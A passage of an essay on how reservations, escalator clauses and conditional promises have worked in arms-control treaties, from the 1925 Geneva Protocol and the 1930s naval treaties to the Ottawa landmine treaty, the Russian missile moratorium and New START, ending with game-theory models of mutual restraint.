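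Other states withdrew their reservations later or in stages. The United Nations' *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2004), a note by the Secretary-General, lists three changes from late 2002. South Korea withdrew part of its reservations in September. In December Britain withdrew "all remaining reservations", and Portugal followed three days later. By then the Chemical Weapons Convention had been in force for more than five years, with Britain a party throughout, so the part of Britain's reservation that covered gas had been of no practical use.

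The General Assembly has encouraged these withdrawals through a series of non-binding resolutions. In November 1998, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a text calling on states to withdraw their remaining reservations (United Nations, 1998). In 2000, the sponsors had to correct their draft while it was before the committee. The United Nations record of the meeting shows that they changed a line welcoming one state's withdrawal to welcome withdrawals by two states.

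Withdrawals have since slowed. The United Nations' *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (May 2016) reports that no state had withdrawn a reservation since the General Assembly's previous resolution on the subject, in 2014. Neither that note nor the one from 2004 gives a total of the reservations still in force. According to a National Defense University history (2022), most of the states that ratified the Protocol reserved a right to use gas against non-parties or in retaliation. Zanders writes that most parties have now withdrawn their reservations. The states that still have them are therefore probably a minority of those that made them, but they include the United States and China.

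Hardly any government opposes the resolutions openly. The 2000 text passed in committee by 144 votes to none, with Israel, Micronesia, South Korea and the United States abstaining (United Nations, 2000). The full Assembly adopted a similar text in 2004 by 179 to none with five abstentions, and in 2024 the vote was 181 to none with two abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2004 and 2024). Israel and the United States abstained in the committee vote a few weeks before the 2024 Assembly vote.

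Neither government seems to have given its reasons. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024), compiled by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists Ukraine as the only state that explained its vote on this text. Part of the reason may be that both countries have reservations and did not want to vote for a call to withdraw them. It can't be the whole reason, because China also has a reservation and did not abstain in the committee.

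Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention but never ratified it, and it has not joined the Biological Weapons Convention. The Geneva Protocol is therefore the main treaty limit on its use of chemical or biological weapons, and its 1969 reservation still has a practical effect. The United States is a party to both conventions, so its reservation would matter only if it left the chemical one. Washington may be keeping that option open, or it may not think it worth the trouble to change a text the Senate approved in 1974. In any case, customary law would restrict how either country could use its reservation.

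### Treaties that forbid reservations

Like Article XXII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the four later arms treaties in the table forbid reservations to their articles. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, however, allows reservations that are compatible with its object and purpose.

| Treaty | Rule on reservations | Ratifications needed to take effect | Notice needed to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
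| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Forbidden for the articles and annexes; compatible ones allowed for the protocol on verification | All 44 states named in an annex | Six months |
| Landmines, 1997 | Forbidden | Any 40 | Six months, or until the end of a war the state is fighting |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Forbidden | Any 30 | Six months, or until the end of a war the state is fighting |
| Nuclear weapons prohibition, 2017 | Forbidden | Any 50 | Twelve months, or until the end of a war the state is fighting |

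Three of these treaties ban possession, so the problem of owning a weapon toward only some countries applies to them directly. The test ban prohibits nuclear explosions rather than bombs, but it raises the same problem. A country that sets off a bomb under its own desert learns how to build a better weapon against everyone, so it can't suspend the ban toward India while still observing it toward France.

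The treaties in the last three rows restrict withdrawal more than the chemical and biological conventions do. A state that gives notice during a war, or enters one before the notice period ends, must keep obeying the treaty until the fighting stops. The drafters evidently expected governments to be most tempted to leave during a war, when they most wanted the weapon. States can still withdraw in peacetime, and several of Russia's neighbours have since left the landmine treaty this way.

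Governments still worry about their rivals when a treaty forbids reservations, so they address that worry in other ways. The test ban cannot enter into force until forty-four named countries ratify it, which gives each of them a veto, and it has still not taken effect thirty years after it opened for signature. Three of the other four treaties took effect quickly because they needed no particular country, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined any of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention also took effect without naming essential members, yet it includes all three countries. Its inspections are by far the most elaborate of any of the treaties in force, which may help explain why they were willing to join.

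A government may also try to get around a ban on reservations by calling its statement something else. A declaration that only explains how a state understands a treaty is not a reservation, but one that changes the treaty's effect is, whatever its title. Writing about the laws of war in *The reservations to the Protocols additional to the Geneva Conventions*, Gaudreau (2003) points out that states give different names to statements with the same effect, and that vague wording often makes it hard to tell what a government intends. An article that forbids reservations therefore works only if other parties or a court are willing to judge a statement by its effect rather than its name.

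### Where conditions survived

Conditions have lasted longest in the rules on how armies fight. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the 1949 Geneva Conventions, protects civilians from attack in wars between states and bans reprisals against them. Like those conventions, it has no article on reservations.

The Red Cross had wanted the Protocol to include an article on reservations. According to Gaudreau, its draft would have banned reservations to certain fundamental provisions and made every other reservation lapse after five years unless the state renewed it. The negotiators dropped the article and relied on the general rules of treaty law. By 2003 thirty-four states had made nearly 150 statements about the Protocol, and no party had objected to any of them. Gaudreau regrets this, because an objection is one of the few ways to press a state to withdraw a reservation. The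 five-year limit would have put some of the same pressure on governments without requiring anyone to object. It might have ended reservations like Britain's on gas, which stayed in place for years after it had stopped being useful.

When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it accepted the rules that protect civilians on the condition that any enemy would "scrupulously observe" them too. If an enemy made serious and deliberate attacks on civilians or on protected objects such as hospitals' water supplies or places of worship, Britain would consider itself entitled to take measures that the Protocol otherwise forbids.

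The statement is much stricter than Britain's gas reservation of 1930. A minor or accidental violation does not trigger it. Britain may retaliate only after the enemy has ignored a formal warning, and the decision must come from the highest level of government. The sole purpose must be to make the enemy stop, the measures may not be disproportionate or break the 1949 Conventions, and they must end when the violations end. The text does not hold an enemy responsible for violations by its allies. In effect, Britain wrote the customary limits on reprisals into the condition, which settled most of the questions the French wording of 1926 had left open.

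Britain alone would still decide whether its enemy had broken the rules. There is also a moral objection, which applies less strongly to gas on a battlefield. The people who would lose protection are civilians on the other side, who have broken no rule and may have no influence on the government that did. The Protocol bans reprisals against civilians for this reason.

A kind of membership condition also survived. Gaudreau reports that Oman, Qatar, Syria and the United Arab Emirates joined Additional Protocol I with declarations that they did not recognise Israel and owed it no obligations under the treaty. These declarations had no immediate effect because Israel is not a party, and customary law binds all the states involved anyway. Israel had objected when Arab states made similar declarations under the Geneva Protocol and the 1949 Conventions. A government can exclude a named country from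 its promises about how to fight, but it could not sensibly do so with a promise to destroy its chemical weapons.

Additional Protocol I also contains a condition, but one that extends the treaty's protection. Under Article 96, parties remain bound toward one another even when a state in the conflict is not a party, whereas a general participation clause would release them. They are also bound toward that state if it accepts and applies the Protocol's rules, so a country that never ratified can gain the treaty's protection during a war.

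The same article lets a movement fighting colonial rule or foreign occupation take on the treaty's duties, and gain the same rights as a state, by making a declaration. Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Ireland and South Korea made statements limiting which movements can do this, either by requiring a regional organisation to recognise the movement first or by reserving the decision on recognition for themselves. Gaudreau thinks these statements probably pass the compatibility test, since the states don't dispute that the rules apply in such wars.

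### Tear gas in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and their war has strained the convention's unconditional ban. On the eve of the Geneva Protocol's centenary, Ukraine told the United Nations that Russian forces had used munitions containing hazardous chemicals 9,388 times between February 2023 and May 2025 (Melnyk, 2025, *Letter dated 16 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Ukraine*). The letter lists the tear gases CS and CN, foul-smelling compounds, and chloropicrin, which armies used as a choking agent in the First World War. Over the same period, 2,509 Ukrainian service members sought medical help for symptoms of exposure.

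The figures come from Ukraine. Two OPCW reports, from November 2024 and February 2025, confirmed that material Ukraine had supplied contained CS, but this alone does not establish who fired it.

The letter asks all states to hold Russia accountable and calls for new instruments to enforce the rules and punish violators. It does not claim a right to reply with gas. The convention does not release Ukraine from its obligations, however many attacks Ukraine records. Under a French-style reservation, the confirmed use of a single tear gas grenade could have released Ukraine from the Protocol's whole ban on gas and germ weapons toward Russia, if the Protocol is read as covering tear gas.

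It is hard to say how much of Ukraine's restraint is due to the treaty. Ukraine depends on governments that support the ban, and if it used gas itself, it could lose more in weapons and money from them than it gained on the front. It also has no declared chemical arsenal, but a ban on possession is meant to work this way, by ensuring that a government that wants to retaliate has no chemical weapons to use.

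Holding Russia to account has been much harder. In the committee votes of late 2024, a Polish text condemning chemical weapons use passed by 155 to 9, with 16 abstentions. The United Nations reported that Russia, China, Iran and Syria were among those voting against. The text condemned past use in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and Britain. Poland's delegate called for a swift reaction to any threat of use, including in Ukraine, while Syria's called the text politicised and selective. The Security Council could impose penalties, but Russia can veto them. The convention has not stopped the attacks that Ukraine alleges, but it has kept them from leading to gas attacks by both armies.

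## Other ways to respond to a rival outside the treaty

Ukraine has not claimed a right to use gas in response to Russia's use of it, but in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending another unconditional ban, the 1997 treaty against landmines. Russia never joined that treaty and has mined Ukrainian land on a large scale. The treaty forbids reservations, so Ukraine had no reciprocity reservation to invoke.

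Some treaties have an escalator clause, which lets parties exceed the limits by a stated amount or through a stated procedure when a rival does. Britain, the United States and Japan used such clauses in the 1930s. Otherwise a government can withdraw, as five of Russia's neighbours have recently chosen to do. It can also do without a treaty and publicly promise to hold back for as long as its rival does. Russia has twice offered such a promise.

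### Extra destroyers under the 1930 treaty

Escalator clauses suit weapons that a treaty limits rather than bans. Negotiators can raise a ceiling on warship tonnage by a tenth, for example, but a ban on gas attacks has no ceiling to raise.

Part III of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the smaller warships of Britain, the United States and Japan. France and Italy could not settle their differences and stayed out of it. According to the New Zealand Herald editorial *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), the three parties then added a safeguard as an afterthought, because they expected Franco-Italian rivalry in the Mediterranean to threaten Britain.

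The safeguard was Article 21, whose official text is in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers and public documents. A party could use it if new warships built by an outsider "materially affected" its national security "in the opinion of that Party". It had to tell the other two how much it would add, in which categories of ship, and why, but it didn't have to wait or get their approval. The others could then make "a proportionate increase" in the same categories, and all three had to consult.

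This release is much narrower than the one in the French gas reservation, because a party had to name a figure in advance and its remaining obligations stayed in force. But the increase could spread to countries that the outsider did not threaten. If Italy built submarines and Britain responded, Japan could expand too, because the clause preserved the ratio between the three parties' navies.

Britain first invoked Article 21 on 15 July 1936, announcing that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers on top of the 150,000 tons the treaty allowed. The Herald's editorial defended the decision, pointing out that European countries outside the treaty had laid down or planned more than seventy submarines. Most of Britain's destroyers dated from 1917–19 and were wearing out at the same time, and only 27 new ships were due to replace 117.

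The United States replied that it must "very reluctantly" keep 40,000 tons of its own. Japan was entitled to about 28,000 tons but did not have enough old destroyers to make up the total. It therefore proposed to keep some 11,000 tons of destroyers and 15,600 tons of submarines, according to the Horowhenua Chronicle's *Old Naval Vessels* (1936).

Article 21 allowed a matching increase only in the categories the first party had specified, and Britain had specified destroyers. Japan gave no legal argument for counting submarines. An American newspaper correspondent expected Washington to treat the Japanese step as a separate use of the clause, and Japan to justify it by pointing to Soviet submarines in the Pacific. Within two months, Japan had used Britain's response to submarines in Europe as an occasion to keep more submarines in Asia.

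The Herald complained that a legitimate safeguard had become "an instrument of disquiet". It also suspected that the American and Japanese decisions had more to do with their antagonism toward each other than with British destroyers. If so, the clause gave both governments a justification for something they already wanted to do.

Britain used the article again that December, to keep five old cruisers. Sir Samuel Hoare, the navy minister, told the Commons that the "deterioration of the general international situation" made it a bad time to scrap useful ships (Hansard, 1936). That was sensible, but the article required new construction by an outsider, and Hoare did not mention any. The United States had already promised not to object. Since each party judged for itself whether its security was affected, it could interpret the condition very loosely as long as the others didn't mind.

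Neither decision did much harm to the treaty. Both concerned old ships that would otherwise have been scrapped, and the tonnage limits were due to expire at the end of 1936 anyway.

### A gun limit that depended on Japan

The next naval treaty, signed in London in March 1936, limited the size and guns of individual ships but no longer limited the total size of each navy. It also required the parties to tell one another what they planned to build. The United States, France, Britain, several British dominions and India signed it, but Japan and Italy did not.

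Under Article 4 of the text that NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* reproduces, no battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 14 inches. The gun limit had a condition. If any party to the Washington naval treaty of 1922 failed to agree to it before the new treaty took effect, and by 1 April 1937 at the latest, the limit would become 16 inches. (This Washington treaty dealt with the size of navies. The five powers signed it on the same day as the one on submarines and gas.)

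The condition worked like a membership condition, except that the limit rose instead of disappearing. Nobody had to claim a threat, give notice or consult, and no party could use the release to go beyond 16 inches. The drafters knew that Japan's agreement was in doubt. A telegram published by the US State Department describes an appeal that Britain prepared. The British ambassador was to ask Japan for assurances on the gun limit and urge it to do nothing that would make other powers invoke the escalator clause and "so bring the whole Treaty system to the ground".

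Japan declined the 14-inch limit on 27 March 1937, five days before the deadline. When a member of parliament suggested that the treaty was now worth practically nothing, the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, replied that he "would not at all assume that", according to Hansard (1937). The treaty's other limits remained. Later that year the United States asked Britain, France, Italy and Japan whether they would keep to 14 inches anyway, explaining in a telegram in the US State Department archive that it would soon have to choose guns for two battleships. It would accept 14-inch guns only if the other main naval powers did too.

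The United States benefited more than Britain when the gun limit rose. The historian Matthew Wright explains on the website Navy General Board that Britain had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936. British admirals expected Japan to reject the 14-inch limit and hoped to fit 16-inch guns, but Japan would not commit early. Britain therefore built three more ships with 14-inch guns, like the two it had already started. American shipbuilders were on a slightly later schedule and could switch their new class to the larger gun.

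Britain had wanted the smaller gun most, largely to save money, but it ended up with five battleships that carried it while its partners and rivals were free to build bigger guns. Japan caused this merely by staying silent. An outsider can do the same whenever a limit depends on a condition with a late deadline and the parties must make expensive decisions before they know whether the limit will hold.

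### The battleship limit rises to 45,000 tons

Under Article 25 of the 1936 treaty, if a non-party authorised, built or acquired a ship beyond the treaty's limits, each party could depart from those limits as far as it considered necessary for its security. The ceiling on battleship size did not rise automatically, because a party that wanted to depart from it first had to notify the others, stating precisely what it proposed and why. The parties then had to consult to keep departures to a minimum. After three months, every party was free to depart unless they had agreed otherwise.

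| Clause | Trigger | Procedure | Size of the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930, Article 21 | New warships built by an outsider that, in a party's own opinion, affect its security | Notice with figures and reasons; no wait | The increase announced; others may match it in proportion |
| 1936, Article 4 | Failure of any party to the Washington naval treaty to accept the 14-inch limit in time | None | Guns of up to 16 inches for everyone |
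| 1936, Article 25 | An outsider's ship beyond the treaty's limits | Notice, then three months of consultation | As much as each party thinks necessary, unless the parties agree on a new limit |

The trigger in Article 25 was stricter than the 1930 trigger because it required a ship or a decision to build one. This made it harder to invoke against a government that kept its shipbuilding secret.

By January 1938 the American naval attaché in Tokyo, Captain Harold Bemis, was reporting that Japan was building two battleships of considerably more than 35,000 tons. According to an essay on NavWeaps, the British, French and German attachés guessed 45,000, while the Soviet attaché thought the ships would barely exceed the limit. Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for information. Japan refused on 12 February, and Hansard (1938) records that it also refused to discuss future limits.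 A chronology on ibiblio quotes Japan as telling Washington that there was "no fair disarmament treaty to which Japan is a party".

In a telegram of 8 March, the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull (1938), admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that a country outside the treaty had exceeded the limits, and called the use of Article 25 "open to serious objection". But he thought Japan's refusal to provide information definitely affected American security.

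Britain treated Japan's silence as evidence. Its formal note, which Papers Past's *Navy Strength* summarises from a wire report of April 1938, cited reports that Japan was building or had authorised oversized ships. Japan had refused to deny the reports, so Britain said it had "no alternative but to regard them as being substantially correct". The American note was similar.

The inference was reasonable and happened to be right, but it is risky as a general rule because a weaker country may have other reasons for secrecy. According to the same wire report, Japan said that a country with an inferior navy could not safely reveal its plans. A government that treated every refusal to answer as a violation could have released itself from almost any treaty limit when its rival was secretive.

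The parties then had to agree how far to depart from the treaty's limits. Hull had wanted no upper limit on the size of ships or guns. Britain wanted to stay near 40,000 tons, partly because wider ships would not fit its docks. France said it would not use the clause unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons. On 30 June 1938 Britain, France and the United States agreed on 45,000 tons and kept the gun limit at 16 inches. The navy minister, Duff Cooper, told parliament that the new tonnage limit was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest on which the parties could agree, according to Hansard (1938).

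Britain signed similar terms with Germany, with which it had a separate naval agreement. It also announced that it would not build above 40,000 tons for now, and hoped other European navies would do the same. Italy joined the new protocol that December (UK Parliament, *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936*, 1938).

### What the limited release saved

The new ceiling did restrain the United States. According to Wright, the navy's first sketches for a fast battleship in early 1938 began at just over 49,000 tons, but the Iowa class that followed was built to the new limit. Without Article 25, Washington would probably have had to choose between accepting 35,000 tons and breaking the treaty, which contained no ordinary right to withdraw. The clause gave Britain three months to bargain the Americans down to a fixed limit, and the parties still had to exchange building plans.

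The release did nothing to limit Japan, whose ships were the reason for it. The two Yamato-class battleships displaced well over 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, far beyond what most attachés had guessed. As late as October 1942, American naval intelligence put them at 35,000 tons with 16-inch guns. The Japanese navy's misleading name for the guns later helped to prolong the mistake about their size. The parties didn't know how large the ships were, so they could not have matched them on purpose.

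Lifting the limit also gave Japan an excuse to build bigger ships. Japanese naval circles responded to the American announcement by warning that Japan would have to build them if others did, although it was already doing so.

The ceiling lasted about fifteen months. According to a telegram in the US State Department archive, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India suspended the whole treaty when war began in September 1939. They invoked Article 24, which allowed a party at war to do this. The United States was neutral, but Hull (1939) gave notice on 2 October that it was suspending its obligations too, because several other parties had. Article 24 required the parties to consult about restoring the limits after the war, but the treaty was due to expire at the end of 1942, well before the war ended.

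The limited release preserved some restraint among countries that were mostly not each other's rivals. This was useful because Britain could not afford a building race with the United States as well as with Japan. But the limited release was little better than no treaty as a response to Japan.

### Russia's neighbours leave the landmine treaty

The 1997 landmine treaty, or Ottawa Convention, bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. More than 160 states joined, but Russia, China, the United States, India and Pakistan did not. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, which all border Russia, began to withdraw in 2025.

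None of the five was at war, so each could leave six months after giving notice to the United Nations. Finland gave notice in July 2025, so its withdrawal would take effect in January 2026. Babaiev reports in *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from Ottawa landmine ban* that Finland and Lithuania planned to start making mines for their own use in 2026.

According to Ukraine's foreign ministry, Russia's aggression against Ukraine had forced the five states to reconsider a ban that Russia did not share. The ministry called their withdrawal a joint political decision, as Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025) reports. The change was in Russia's conduct toward a neighbour, since Russia was already outside the treaty when all five joined.

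Withdrawal is simple and clearly lawful, but it is far broader than the problem it addresses. A government that leaves because of Russia may then make, store and sell mines with no treaty limit on their number or on where it lays them. It also has no duty to rejoin if Russia becomes less threatening. By comparison, Article 21 of the 1930 naval treaty required Britain to say how many tons it wanted.

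Customary law prohibits the use of gas even by states outside the treaties, but it is unlikely to do the same for anti-personnel mines. Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* notes that countries with significant conflicts or tense borders, such as Israel, India, Pakistan and South Korea, have stayed outside the treaty. So it would be difficult to argue that Finland or Lithuania must still follow its rules after leaving.

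### Ukraine tries to suspend the treaty

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the fighting ends. President Zelenskyy signed a decree in June 2025 to begin withdrawing, but the government then chose suspension, which the treaty does not mention.

Parliament approved it, with 299 of the 334 members present voting in favour. No party opposed it, and the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* found hardly any notable opposition in the country afterwards. Ukraine said in a notice circulated by the United Nations (2025) that it had decided to suspend the treaty's operation "as of July 17, 2025", in accordance with the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

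Ukraine relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which in limited cases lets a state withdraw from or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. It could not suspend the treaty for breach, because Russia was not a party and so had not broken it. Ukraine's foreign ministry argued that nobody could have foreseen the invasion when Ukraine signed in 1999 and ratified in 2005. It also argued that Russia's mass use of mines since 2022 had given the aggressor an "asymmetric advantage", and that the ban now restricted Ukraine's right to defend itself.

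Human Rights Watch (2025) replied that Article 62 does not apply to armed conflict. The landmine treaty itself is another reason to doubt Ukraine's argument. Nobody foresaw this particular invasion, but the drafters foresaw that a party at war might want to leave and decided that the ban should continue.

In July 2025 Human Rights Watch acknowledged that Ukraine faced an existential threat from a country that used mines with callous disregard for civilians, but it objected that the mine ban treaty allows neither reservations nor a pause in wartime. JURIST's *Ukraine condemned for withdrawing from mine ban treaty* (2025) quotes other campaigners who feared a precedent that could weaken humanitarian treaties in every war.

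Austria, Belgium, Colombia, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland were among the parties that sent the United Nations formal objections to Ukraine's suspension, whereas no party to the Geneva Protocol is known to have objected to a gas reservation before 1970. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that the parties to the suspended treaty rejected the suspension at their annual meeting in December 2025 and reaffirmed that the obligations apply during armed conflict. Their decision makes it harder for the next government to call a suspension lawful, but it could not change the military situation that led Ukraine to try one.

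### Whether a conditional clause would have helped

According to Babel, a Ukrainian news site, Ukraine's parliament suspended the treaty only until Russia's armed aggression completely stops. An escalator clause could have given every party a similar conditional option. It might have let a country invaded by a non-party lay mines on its own territory, mark and record them, and resume the full ban when the war ended.

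Under such a clause, Ukraine would have stayed in the treaty, and the other parties could have demanded maps of its minefields and insisted on clearance. The five neighbours might have stayed too, knowing they could use mines if Russia attacked them. A limited release also suits mines better than gas shells, because an army can fire shells at any country within range, while mines buried along Finland's eastern border don't threaten Belgium. One state's preparations would therefore give most other parties no reason to rearm.

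A government can't lay mines on the day of an invasion unless it already has them. Ukraine had more than six million at ratification, according to Militarnyi's *Zelenskyi Approves Suspension of the Ottawa Convention for Ukraine*. A clause that allowed use after an attack would have given Ukraine, and every other party with a dangerous neighbour, a reason to keep mines. So many states are outside the treaty that this would have applied to much of the world, and the ban on possession would have restrained only countries that felt safe.

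Mines also differ from warships in whom they harm. Norwegian People's Aid reports that 84 per cent of landmine victims in 2023 were civilians and 37 per cent were children. A Ukrainian minefield may slow a Russian advance, but it can also kill Ukrainian farmers years later. Russia's use of mines doesn't reduce that harm, so reciprocity is a poor basis for a rule on mines. The organisation credits the global ban with cutting annual casualties by more than 75 per cent since the late 1990s, although other factors, such as the end of some wars, may have contributed.

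A narrow clause would probably have suited Ukraine, which Russia had invaded, better than the five states that left. Those five wanted to produce and prepare mines before any attack, so a clause that kept them in the treaty would have had to apply when a state was only threatened. Each government would then have judged the threat for itself, as Britain did in 1936. Allowing preparations because Russia looks dangerous comes close to making the ban depend on Russia's membership, and the treaty could hardly have covered the arsenals of 160 parties on those terms.

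Because the treaty has no such clause, five countries have rejected all of it, including parts they might otherwise have kept. But the other parties did not follow them, and 165 states other than Ukraine still belonged at the end of November 2025, according to Human Rights Watch. So far, this supports the drafters' decision to leave the clause out, at least for a weapon that most countries can do without.

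### Russia's moratorium on missiles

A public promise to match a rival avoids these drafting problems because it needs no agreed text. Russia made such a promise after the collapse of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Under that 1987 agreement, Washington and Moscow gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, eliminating more than 2,600. The United States began accusing Russia of violations in 2014, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Russia exits nuclear treaty with U.S* (2025), and withdrew in 2019.

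President Putin then promised to keep such Russian missiles out of every region where the United States had not placed its own, as Arms Control Today's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* reports. This condition was fairly precise, since American missiles in Asia would have freed Russia to deploy its own there but not in Europe.

In December 2021, Russia proposed a formal agreement with different terms. Neither country would deploy the missiles abroad, or at home within range of the other's territory. The difference matters to Europe because the 2021 proposal would have allowed Russia to deploy, on its own soil, missiles that could reach Berlin but not the United States. The 2019 promise ruled out such missiles as long as there were no American missiles in the region.

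NATO did not match Russia's moratorium, and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia lifts moratorium on deployment of intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* (2025) reports Moscow's complaint that it had been unwilling to do so. The United States had accused Russia of already cheating on the treaty, so a promise without inspectors was unlikely to persuade NATO governments.

On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by its self-imposed moratorium. It cited American progress toward deploying missiles in Europe and the Asia-Pacific, including plans to place the Typhon and Dark Eagle systems in Germany from 2026, according to Millennium Post's *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (2025).

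The timing doesn't fit the original condition well. Under the 2019 wording, Russia could deploy missiles in a region once American ones were there, but the ones meant for Germany had not arrived. In the translation by the state news agency TASS, the ministry described a situation "developing towards the de facto deployment" of American missiles. Russia had changed the trigger from an actual deployment to an expected one, and it ended the promise everywhere at once. It could do this without anyone's agreement and without giving notice, whereas Hull had to find some justification under Article 25 and then wait three months.

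A public pledge may still be useful while it lasts, because it shows a rival what the government wants and makes a sudden reversal slightly more embarrassing. But the government can change the pledge's condition on its own, so a rival can't safely plan its own forces around the pledge.

### The offer to keep New START's limits

Russia's other offer concerned New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which expired in February 2026. President Putin had said that Russia would voluntarily observe the treaty's limits for another year, but only if the United States did the same. Mamrov (2026) restates the offer in *Гатилов*, a report for the Russian state broadcaster Vesti.

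Unlike the missile moratorium, the offer had an end date and numerical limits that both governments knew from years of experience. It required no ratification. Either side could match it with a public statement, and the other could stop complying if it saw a violation.

The United States did not accept on those terms. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026), Washington said it wanted an improved agreement that included China. In effect, this made a limit between two countries depend on a third joining. Under the 1930 naval treaty, by contrast, three countries accepted limits without France and Italy, and Article 21 let the three expand their navies if outsiders' building became dangerous. Washington and Moscow could similarly have kept their limits and agreed how far each might exceed them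 if China's arsenal passed a certain size, though measuring that arsenal would have been a problem.

The governments may have had a looser understanding for a time. Two days after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked, but saw little agreement on what a future treaty might contain. By late May the Russian foreign ministry was describing the dialogue on strategic stability as temporarily closed. When the six months ended in August, a source told Kommersant that no dialogue was taking place and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

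The two countries have not necessarily exceeded the old limits. In July 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, accused Washington of claiming "a free hand" but acknowledged that it was not yet talking directly about more warheads. He was concerned that the United States had said it was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles quickly and to convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons again. Such preparations may not exceed any limit at first, but they shorten the time a rival would have to respond.

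In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" because they would take a long time. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that no nuclear arms control treaty remained between the two countries. In November, Russia's military allies still regretted the failure of its offer, according to *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

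Later that month Putin, Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), also for Sputnik, reports that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". All three governments whose participation was in question could accept this statement because it did not require any of them to limit its warheads.

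## When a conditional promise holds and when it collapses

Russia's offer to keep New START's limits for a year if the United States did the same was about as simple as conditional promises get. Whether rivals can rely on such a promise depends largely on how much each would gain by breaking it and how soon the other would find out. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can put rough numbers on these factors. Modelers invent the scores they assign to each outcome, so the models can show which conditions matter but not how long an actual treaty would last.

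### The same promise in two different games

Suppose two states each choose, in every period, whether to hold back or to race. Racing could mean building a weapon or using it. A state's payoff is T if it races while the other holds back, R if both hold back, P if both race, and S if it holds back while the other races.

| What happens | Payoff | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
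| This state cheats alone | T | 4 | 2 |
| Both hold back | R | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | P | 1 | 1 |
| This state holds back alone | S | 0 | 0 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 against a rival that holds back, and 1 instead of 0 against a rival that races. If the two meet only once, "I will if you will" achieves nothing, because a state that believed its rival's promise would still gain by breaking its own. Both race and get 1, though each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

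In an assurance game, each state does better when both show restraint than when it cheats while its rival complies, so it wants to hold back as long as its rival does. A conditional promise is worth making here because both sides would want to keep it. But they may still end up racing, because a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too.

The payoffs determine how much a state must trust its rival for restraint to be the better choice. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, p must be at least (P−S) / [(P−S) + (R−T)], which is 50 per cent with the scores in the table.

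Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would be an assurance game. Such a race could provoke a war or produce a system that nobody controls, and even a controlled system could give a few people unchecked power at home. In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their table shows the two unequal outcomes in the reverse of the usual order, but the text makes the meaning clear.) A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They conclude that cooperation could be possible even if verification is far from perfect.

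That conclusion depends heavily on the payoff for holding back alone. Katzke and Futerman also assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, which would leave its rival at its mercy. If holding back alone is worth −71 instead of 0, the confidence a state needs that its rival will also hold back rises from 11 to 90 per cent. They could reply that a joint race would be nearly as disastrous, which would lower the figure again. But a government that fears its rival more than it fears the technology will want much better evidence before it holds back.

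A government also can't tell from a promise whether its rival prefers joint restraint or intends to cheat, since either kind of state can use the same words. A state's preference can also vary with its opponent. The European powers of 1939, whose officers disliked gas and whose enemies had it, may well have preferred joint restraint. Italy, by contrast, could gain by using gas because the enemy it was fighting had none.

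Treaty law can remove some of the temptation, because a reservation frees the other parties as well as the state that makes it. In principle, this leaves two states with a choice between joint restraint (3 in the table) and joint freedom (1), and both should choose restraint. Fon and Parisi (2006), in *The Economics of Treaty Ratification*, found that this matching solves the prisoner's dilemma quite effectively, though it may not discourage every reservation when states have different incentives. But it matches only legal duties, so a state that accepts the whole rule and then secretly breaks it still gets the temptation payoff, T.

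### How soon a breach must come to light

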